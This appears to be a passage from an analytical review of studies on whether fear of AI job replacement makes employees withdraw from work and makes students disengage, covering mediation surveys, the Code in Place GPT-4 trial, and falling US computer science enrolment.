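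In the second wave, Yang measures the three kinds of identity threat indirectly, using professional identity for threats to value, meaningful work for threats to meaning and job insecurity for threats to enactment. Job insecurity is the loosest match, because its sample statement is "It is very likely that I will soon lose my job", and a nurse who loses her job can still be a nurse at another hospital.

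Some studies measure the threats themselves. In the supplement to *When “Who I Am” Is Under Threat*, George, Strauss and colleagues (2023) asked teachers to think about technological change and online teaching, then rate statements such as "I am no longer sure what it means to be a teacher". Yang's respondents rated statements such as "The work I do is meaningful to me". Someone whose work has always been dull could disagree with that without feeling threatened.

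### From expected replacement to withdrawal

Employees who saw a higher risk of being replaced reported more withdrawal eight weeks later. Yang's standardized coefficient was 0.38, so an employee one standard deviation above average on perceived risk would be 0.38 standard deviations above average on withdrawal, with age, gender, education, time with the employer and occupation held constant.

That takes her withdrawal score from 2.00 to about 2.28. For someone two standard deviations above average, who sees almost the highest risk the scale allows, the predicted score is about 2.56, still between "disagree" and the midpoint. Withdrawal clearly rises with perceived risk, but even the most fearful employees did not, on average, say that they had withdrawn.

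Yang then tests whether the link runs through the three measures from the second wave. A variable that passes on the effect of one thing to another is a mediator, and the part of the effect that passes through it is an indirect effect. Its size is the product of two coefficients. For meaningful work:

- An employee one standard deviation higher on perceived risk scored 0.22 standard deviations lower on meaningfulness.
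- Among employees with the same perceived risk, professional identity and job insecurity, one who scored a standard deviation lower on meaningfulness scored 0.35 higher on withdrawal.

The indirect effect is therefore (−0.22) × (−0.35) = 0.077. It is positive because higher risk goes with less meaning, and less meaning goes with more withdrawal. It equals about 0.06 points on the withdrawal scale.

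| Mediator | Risk to mediator | Mediator to withdrawal | Product | Indirect effect Yang reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional identity | −0.17 | −0.15 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| Meaningful work | −0.22 | −0.35 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Job insecurity | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.14 |

The products of the coefficients nearly match the reported effects for meaningful work and job insecurity, but not for professional identity. The coefficients in this table come from Yang's regression table. Her text gives −0.26 and −0.28 for professional identity, which multiply to 0.07. The raw correlation between perceived risk and professional identity is −0.19, which suggests that the smaller figure in the regression table is right and that this path is weak.

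When Yang adds the three mediators to the model, the coefficient for perceived risk falls from 0.38 to 0.11, so the indirect effects should add up to 0.27. The reported effects add up to 0.31, and the products of the path coefficients add up to 0.23. The effect sizes are therefore approximate, but job insecurity is the largest path in both sets of figures.

The path through job insecurity is also the least surprising. People who think AI is likely to replace their occupation will naturally think they are more likely to lose their job. The two measures correlate at 0.64, the strongest correlation between perceived risk and anything else in the survey. They aren't identical, since Yang found that the answers fitted a model with two separate concepts better than one that merged them. But this path mostly confirms what psychologists knew long before ChatGPT, that insecure employees tend to withdraw.

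### Confidence with technology

Technological self-efficacy is a person's belief that they can master new and technically demanding tasks. Yang measured it in the first wave with five statements. One was that the respondent's first reaction to having to learn a high-tech task is to feel confident they can do it.

The paths through professional identity and meaningful work were weaker among confident employees. Yang found that the indirect effect through meaningful work was 0.26 for employees one standard deviation below average in confidence and −0.02, practically zero, for those one standard deviation above. One possible reason is that people who expect to master new tools can see AI as one more thing they are good at, rather than as proof that their skills no longer matter.

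The indirect effect through job insecurity fell only from 0.33 to 0.23. Confident employees who expected AI to replace their occupation still felt insecure and reported more withdrawal. This is reasonable, because being good with AI doesn't help much if the whole occupation disappears.

"Less confident" here means compared with the other employees surveyed. The average confidence score was 4.28 out of 5, so an employee one standard deviation below average scored about 3.8, which is close to "agree". The survey included few people who really doubted that they could learn new technology. Yang recommends training to build confidence, but she didn't test it. Employees who are already confident may differ in other ways, such as having better prospects elsewhere.

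### What three waves leave open

Yang measured the supposed cause first, the mediators next and the outcome last, but measured each only once, so the order of measurement doesn't establish which came first. An employee who lost interest in his job a year ago might say in the first wave that AI could easily do his work, in the second that the work means little to him, and in the third that he makes little effort. His answers would support every step of the model, although he had withdrawn before the first wave.

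Yang acknowledges this and suggests measuring every variable in every wave. *Job Replacement Anxiety and Approach-Avoidance Job Crafting*, a similar three-wave survey of Chinese employees, also warns that its design doesn't establish causal order.

A third factor, such as a company in trouble, could also explain the answers. Yang's adjustment for occupation doesn't help much either, because she appears to have numbered the six occupational groups and entered the number as a single variable, which treats categories such as farming, management and manufacturing as points on a scale. Perceived risk differed between the groups, so some of the 0.38 may reflect differences between kinds of work. Makridis's comparison of the same American workers over time is better evidence on this point, because it at least rules out stable differences between people.

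A Japanese study, *The Impact of AI-Induced Job Replacement Anxiety on Work Motivation, Turnover Intention* (Yamada, Kursim and colleagues, 2026), used a different method to isolate the effect of fear. It analysed a survey of 9,117 employed people who had used AI, conducted from December 2025 to February 2026. The researchers used an index of occupational exposure to AI as an instrument for anxiety. Workers in exposed occupations were more anxious that AI would replace them. If exposure affects motivation only through this anxiety, then any difference in motivation associated with exposure must be due to the anxiety.

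By this method, anxiety reduced engagement and the sense that work is meaningful, and made people more likely to want to quit. It had no clear effect on "quiet quitting", which the researchers measured with statements about doing the bare minimum, taking as many breaks as possible and keeping quiet to avoid extra work. They suggest that frightened workers in Japan don't dare slack off because it would make them look expendable. Middle-aged workers even seemed to cling to their jobs.

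This matters for Yang's result because her scale combines low effort and thoughts of leaving in one score. If Chinese employees react like the Japanese ones, the link she found may come mostly from thoughts of leaving. An employee who works as hard as ever while looking for a safer occupation is responding sensibly to a threat and has hardly disengaged from work.

The assumption behind the Japanese method is doubtful, though. Clerical work is highly exposed to AI, and clerks may find their work less meaningful than nurses do for reasons unrelated to AI. The researchers adjusted for education, income and type of employment, but couldn't compare people within the same broad occupation. The model also implies that people prone to anxiety about AI tend to be *more* engaged in their work for other reasons. The estimated harm therefore depends heavily on whether the instrument is valid.

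### Threatened workers who use AI more

Yang did not ask about using AI. An employee who has stopped caring about her job could score high on withdrawal because she lets ChatGPT do most of it. In another paper from October 2026, *How AI threat perception relates to post-adoptive AI agent engagement*, Yang, Feng and Yang surveyed 387 knowledge workers in China about AI agents, which are systems that can plan a task and use other software to carry it out.

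The researchers measured perceived threat with five statements on a seven-point scale, covering replacement, outdated skills and career prospects. They measured engagement with statements about behavior such as daily use, trying new features and recommending agents to colleagues. They expected threat to lead to engagement in two ways. People who feel threatened may work on their abilities and become more confident in using AI. They may also develop defensive motivation, the wish to learn AI so as not to lose their job or be left behind.

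| Path from perceived threat to engagement | Effect |
|---|---|
| Through confidence in using AI | +0.186 |
| Through defensive motivation | +0.176 |
| Through confidence, then defensive motivation | +0.011 (not significant) |
| Direct | −0.055 (not significant) |
| Total | +0.318 |

Both main paths lead to more use, though they involve different motives. Overall, a worker who scored one point higher on perceived threat scored about a third of a point higher on engagement.

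But the sample could hardly have shown people avoiding AI, because everyone in it had already used agents for at least six months. Suppose 50 of 100 threatened workers refuse to use agents and the other 50 use them intensively, while 80 of 100 unthreatened workers use them a little. Threat would then be putting people off, yet a survey of regular users would find the threatened ones more engaged. The result is still useful evidence that threat doesn't generally make established users give up, and it fits the Danish survey, where few workers gave fear as a reason for not using ChatGPT.

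The direction of the link is also uncertain, since the researchers surveyed everyone only once. Workers may feel more threatened because they have seen what agents can do, as Hartley and colleagues suggest for American users. Some of the link may also come from the wording, since one of the statements about threat mentions the disadvantage of not mastering AI tools, which is close to a reason for learning them.

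Pressure from employers may be another explanation. In thirteen interviews that the researchers held before the survey, one person mentioned performance penalties and another a possible budget cut if the department couldn't show examples of saving time with AI. Such pressure could raise both fear and use of AI. One interviewee said his motives had changed: "Fear pushed me in, but solving problems kept me."

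The two October papers seem to disagree about confidence. Hui Yang found that employees who saw a higher replacement risk were slightly less confident with technology (a correlation of −0.18), whereas Yang and colleagues found that threatened workers were considerably more confident with AI. Differences between the samples probably explain much of this. Yang and colleagues surveyed regular users of agents, who had had six months or more to learn the tool. Threatened workers who had given up on it weren't in the sample, so they didn't lower the average. Hui Yang's respondents included farm workers and clerks who may never have used an agent, and she asked about technology in general.

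Neither survey could identify workers whose fear leads them both to learn to use agents and to care less about their jobs. To do so, a survey would have to measure effort at work and AI use in the same people, and include people who have stopped using AI or never started.

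## An online programming course: did ChatGPT discourage learners?

Learners may put less effort into studying for a job they think AI will take, just as employees who expect AI to replace them may put less effort into their work. The best test so far is a free programming course in 2023, in which a randomly chosen group of students could use GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, inside the course. These students did less of the coursework than the others. In *The GPT Surprise*, Nie, Chandak and colleagues (2024) suggest that offering GPT-4 may have made programming jobs look scarcer, but they did not ask the students whether it had.

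### Who got the offer

Code in Place is an online course for beginners with video lectures, weekly homework and weekly classes with human teachers. In April 2023 it enrolled 8,762 students. The researchers studied the 5,831 who had finished the first week's homework. These students came from 146 countries and were 31 years old on average. The researchers randomly chose 3,581 to get access to GPT-4, and the other 2,250 formed the control group.

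At the start of the fourth week, the first group received an email about the tool and a "ChatGPT" button on their course page. The button led to a short text on the tool's benefits and risks, and then to a chat window. About 78% opened the email, but only 14% (510 students) used the tool before an optional exam nine days later.

The exam had five programming problems, and students got feedback but no official score. They could earn the course certificate without taking the exam, so taking it is a reasonable measure of voluntary effort.

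| | Effect of the offer (percentage points) | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Took the exam | −4.3 | −6.9 to −1.7 |
| Completed week 6 homework | −4.6 | −7.2 to −1.9 |
| Attended week 6 class | −2.8 | −5.4 to −0.3 |

In the control group 48.4% took the exam, compared with 44.1% of those who got the offer, so the offer reduced exam-taking by about one-eleventh. The drops in exam-taking and homework remain statistically significant after correcting for the 15 tests the researchers ran, but the drop in attendance doesn't. Before the offer, the two groups had completed homework at similar rates.

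Skipping an optional exam is a mild form of disengagement from study, but the result is still surprising. The control group got no email, but the distraction of an extra email seems unlikely to explain the result. Other experiments in the same course had announced new features in the same way, and engagement rose.

### Most of the fall came from people who didn't use the tool

Suppose the offer had affected only the 14.2% who used GPT-4. The other 85.8%, of whom 41.1% took the exam, would have done the same without the offer. For the control group as a whole to reach 48.4%, the would-be users in it must have taken the exam at a rate of

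(48.4 − 0.858 × 41.1) / 0.142 ≈ 92.5%

Among students who used the tool, 62.4% took the exam. If the whole effect had come from these students, the tool would have had to put off 30 in every 100 of them, and nearly all of them would have taken the exam without it. Neither is plausible, so the email or the button must have discouraged many students who never opened the chat window.

The researchers' suggestion about jobs is harder to assess because the email didn't mention jobs. It described GPT as an advanced tool that answers questions and holds natural conversations. The text behind the button did say that such tools might become standard in programming, but also that students would need strong programming skills to check GPT's code. Students who never clicked didn't see that text, so if they worried about jobs, they made the connection themselves.

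### Did the tool help those who used it?

Users scored 88.4 out of 100 on the exam, compared with 86.1 in the control group. But users had attended more classes beforehand, so they might have done better anyway. Nie and colleagues therefore compared users' scores with an estimate of what they would have scored without the tool, which gave a gain of 6.8 points.

The estimated gain per user is the average gain among everyone offered the tool divided by 0.142, because only 14.2% of them used it. After the researchers filled in likely scores for students who skipped the exam, the average gain was 0.67 points, which gives 4.7 points per user rather than the 6.8 they report. Their range for the 6.8 figure is 0.3 to 14.1, and the gain isn't statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

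The calculation also assumes that the offer affects scores only through use of the tool, but there is evidence that the offer changed the behaviour of people who didn't use the tool. If the offer put some weaker students off the exam, the average score among those who took it would rise without anyone learning more. The researchers tried to correct for this using what they knew about each student, such as earlier attendance, but they couldn't account for unknown differences. The tool probably helped its users a little.

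### The job threat hypothesis

The first explanation Nie and colleagues offer for the fall in engagement has three steps:

1. Students work harder on a course when they see it as a route to the job they want. Earlier research on introductory programming courses supports this.
2. Reading about GPT-4, or using it, makes them think that there will be fewer programming jobs and more competition for them.
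3. The course then seems less useful, so they put less into it.

The hypothesis fits this course because 46.8% of students wrote on their application that they wanted a programming job. The researchers also found the largest falls among people likely to be looking for work. The gap appeared only among students aged about 22 to 40. Across experience levels, it was largest among students with moderate programming experience, whose exam-taking fell by 7.5 points.

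The researchers' division by experience implies a fall of about 2.6 points among all the other students. That is 4.9 points smaller than the 7.5-point fall, but the margin of error is about 5.6 points, so the difference could be due to chance.

The wish for a programming job is too evenly spread across ages to explain why the gap appeared only between 22 and 40. Among students of job-seeking age, 49.0% wanted such a job, against 43.7% of the rest. If only the students who wanted one had lost heart, the fall should have been about 4.5 points in the first group and 4.0 in the second. Students aged 18 to 22, who will soon be looking for their first job, should also have been affected.

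Nie and colleagues also report that, among students who got the offer, 43.4% of those who wanted a programming job took the exam, compared with 44.7% of the others. The 1.3-point difference is well within the margin of error of about 3.3 points. Even a larger difference would prove little, because students who want a job might be less likely to take an optional exam with or without GPT-4. The proper test would use the control group to check whether the offer had a larger effect on students who wanted a programming job than on the others. The researchers knew everyone's motives from the applications, but they don't report this test.

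The trial randomised access to a tool, and the offer of access reduced engagement. It doesn't show that fear for jobs was the reason, because it neither randomised that fear nor measured it before or after. A follow-up could send some students the same email with an added sentence about programming jobs, then ask all students for the percent chance that they will find a programming job.

### Mistrust, comparison and a better teacher

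Nie and colleagues also consider three explanations that don't involve jobs.

**Mistrust of AI.** Students told the course staff that they worried about privacy, whether they could trust AI, and its role in society. A course that adopts a technology people distrust may lose some of their goodwill, especially if they signed up to learn from human teachers. In an Ipsos poll in 31 countries at about the same time, trust in AI was generally higher in emerging markets than in rich countries. The effect of the offer seems to have varied in a similar way. In the poorest countries, 42.3% of students with the offer took the exam, against 27.5% without it. But only 180 students lived in these countries, and the difference isn't significant after correction. If it is real, it supports mistrust over the job threat as an explanation, since learners in Nigeria or Pakistan presumably want programming jobs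 too.

A beginner who struggles for an hour with a loop may be discouraged to learn that a program can write it in seconds. This is close to the identity threat that Petriglieri describes, and it could affect someone who is learning for fun. But the email didn't show GPT-4 writing any code, so students would have had to know or guess how well it could code.

Some students may have left the course because they preferred learning with ChatGPT, where they were free to ask for complete solutions. They would then have disengaged from the course but not from learning. Only about 2% of students said in a survey that they had used ChatGPT outside the course, which counts against this explanation. However, students who had stopped participating were probably less likely to answer.

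Mistrust seems the best explanation, because it could put off people who never clicked the button and it explains the pattern by country. The British experiment also casts some doubt on the job threat hypothesis, since half an hour with ChatGPT didn't make people more afraid for their jobs. But its participants already had accounts, while the email may have introduced some learners on the course to GPT.

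The trial took place in one voluntary course that students could drop without penalty, during a year of excited and fearful headlines. A university student who has paid fees and is working toward a degree is less likely to stop doing homework because of an email. Most students today would also already know what the email announced.

### Chinese students who feel threatened

A threat to one career could also push students towards another. *Career adaptability under AI-related employment pressure* (Chen and Wang, 2026) surveyed 564 Chinese university students between 20 March and 18 April 2026, almost all of them in the last two years of a first degree or in postgraduate study.

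Students rated statements from 1 to 5. Four measured perceived threat, including one about worrying that AI will take over jobs new graduates could have done. Four others measured goal reengagement, which here means willingness to find a new career goal and work towards it if the old one is blocked. The main outcome was career adaptability, a person's readiness to cope with changes in their career. One statement measuring it was "I can adjust my career plan promptly in response to a changing employment environment".

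The researchers expected threatened students to score higher on all the measures in the table. The coefficients hold constant students' confidence with AI, their use of it, how far they see it as a helpful partner and the support they get from their university:

| Link between perceived threat and | Standardised coefficient |
|---|---|
| Expecting AI skills to help one's career | 0.22 |
| Willingness to pursue new goals | 0.08 (not significant) |
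| Career adaptability | 0.29 |

Threatened students weren't clearly more willing to start again with new goals, but they weren't giving up either. The coefficient was 0.08, with a range of roughly −0.02 to 0.18, which almost rules out a negative link. It was 0.13 and significant among undergraduates, and −0.09 and not significant among the 135 postgraduates. The difference between the two groups was no larger than chance would normally produce.

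When the other factors are not held constant, perceived threat and willingness to pursue new goals correlate at 0.52. This is consistent with students who follow news about AI, use it a lot, worry about it and also make plans, but it could also come from students who agree with whatever they read. All the statements the researchers kept are worded in the same direction, and every pair of measures correlates positively, including worry about AI and confidence in using it (0.46). Chen and Wang ran statistical checks for this kind of bias and found no serious problem, but a habit of agreeing would inflate the link with adaptability too.

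The researchers acknowledge that the direction of that link is also uncertain. Students who are good at adapting may follow the job market more closely and see more of the threat. Most important for the question of disengagement, the sample could hardly include people who had given up, because careers offices and student groups passed on the survey, the researchers excluded students who had never used AI, and nobody who had dropped out could take part. The survey also measured willingness in a hypothetical setback, not what students did after a real one.

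### Fewer computer science students

Enrolment figures record what students did. National Student Clearinghouse's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026) compares American enrolment in autumn 2026 with a year earlier:

| | Change |
|---|---|
| All students | +0.2% |
| Computer and information science, four-year colleges | −12.4% |
| Computer and information science, two-year colleges | −12.3% |
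| Computer and information science, graduate level | −10.4% |
| Health subjects, four-year colleges | +6.2% |

The National Student Clearinghouse's *Computer Science Enrollment Is Cooling* (2026) reports that computer science enrolment had already fallen at every level in autumn 2025, and that it fell by 8.4% at four-year colleges in spring 2026. These are large falls in a field that had grown for most of the past decade, and AI is very good at programming.

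Fear of AI isn't the only explanation. KQED, a Californian public broadcaster, reports that a drop in international students contributed to the earlier falls in enrolment. Students may also avoid a field because its graduates can't find jobs, whatever the cause. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) finds that prospects for graduates in exposed fields were already worsening before language models became widely used, and notes that American interest rates had begun to rise steeply in March 2022. A student who reads about unemployed programmers may blame AI for a problem that started with interest rates. Her fear of AI would still have changed her choice, but enrolment figures can't distinguish her from a student who looked only at the number of vacancies.

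Asking students gives a more direct answer. In Gallup's *College Students Weigh AI's Impact on Majors and Careers*, a survey of 3,801 American students in October 2025, 16% said they had already changed their main subject because of AI's potential impact. The figure was 21% for men and 12% for women. Many more had thought about changing at least a fair amount, including 42% of students on bachelor's degrees. The respondents came from an opt-in panel, and if 5% of them said yes to every question, the true share who had switched would be nearer 12%. GZERO Media (2026) reports that students in technology and vocational programmes were the most likely to reconsider their subject.

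Students who change subject disengage from one field, but their new field may be just as close to AI. The Clearinghouse's *Changing Landscape of Postsecondary Education* reports that students are moving towards applied, data-focused and health-related programmes rather than leaving science and technology. In ABC News' *AI boom means everyone wants to dabble in computer science* (2026), a psychology student in Virginia with no coding background says she took up a minor in AI because it helps her stand out. Northwestern University has fewer new computer science majors, but its computer science department is hiring and teaching more students from other subjects.

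The economist Jacob Light found that enrolment in computer science classes also fell, by about 4.6% at the average college in 2025–26, as The Next Web's *US computer-science enrolment just fell for the first time in 20 years* reports. The number of computer science majors fell by more, as one would expect if students from other subjects were filling some of the seats. Light treats the fall in class enrolment as a warning sign rather than proof that AI is responsible. But Economic Innovation Group's *How Students and Recent Grads are Responding to the Rise of AI* finds that students still choose degrees that lead to AI-exposed occupations, and that these degrees pay the most.

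There is less evidence that students are leaving education altogether. Of those who started a bachelor's degree in computer science in autumn 2024, 85.0% were still studying a year later. That was the lowest share among the ten largest subjects (engineering had the highest, at 93.1%), but only 1.3 points lower than for computer science students who started two years earlier. Dropping out can therefore explain little of the fall in enrolment. Most of it must come from students who chose another subject at the start or switched later.

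In another Gallup report, *The State of Higher Education 2026* (2026), a third of enrolled adults had considered leaving their programme in the previous six months. They most often gave stress and mental health as reasons, followed by cost. In the October survey, however, 12% of students said that concern about AI's effect on the job market was an important reason they had enrolled.
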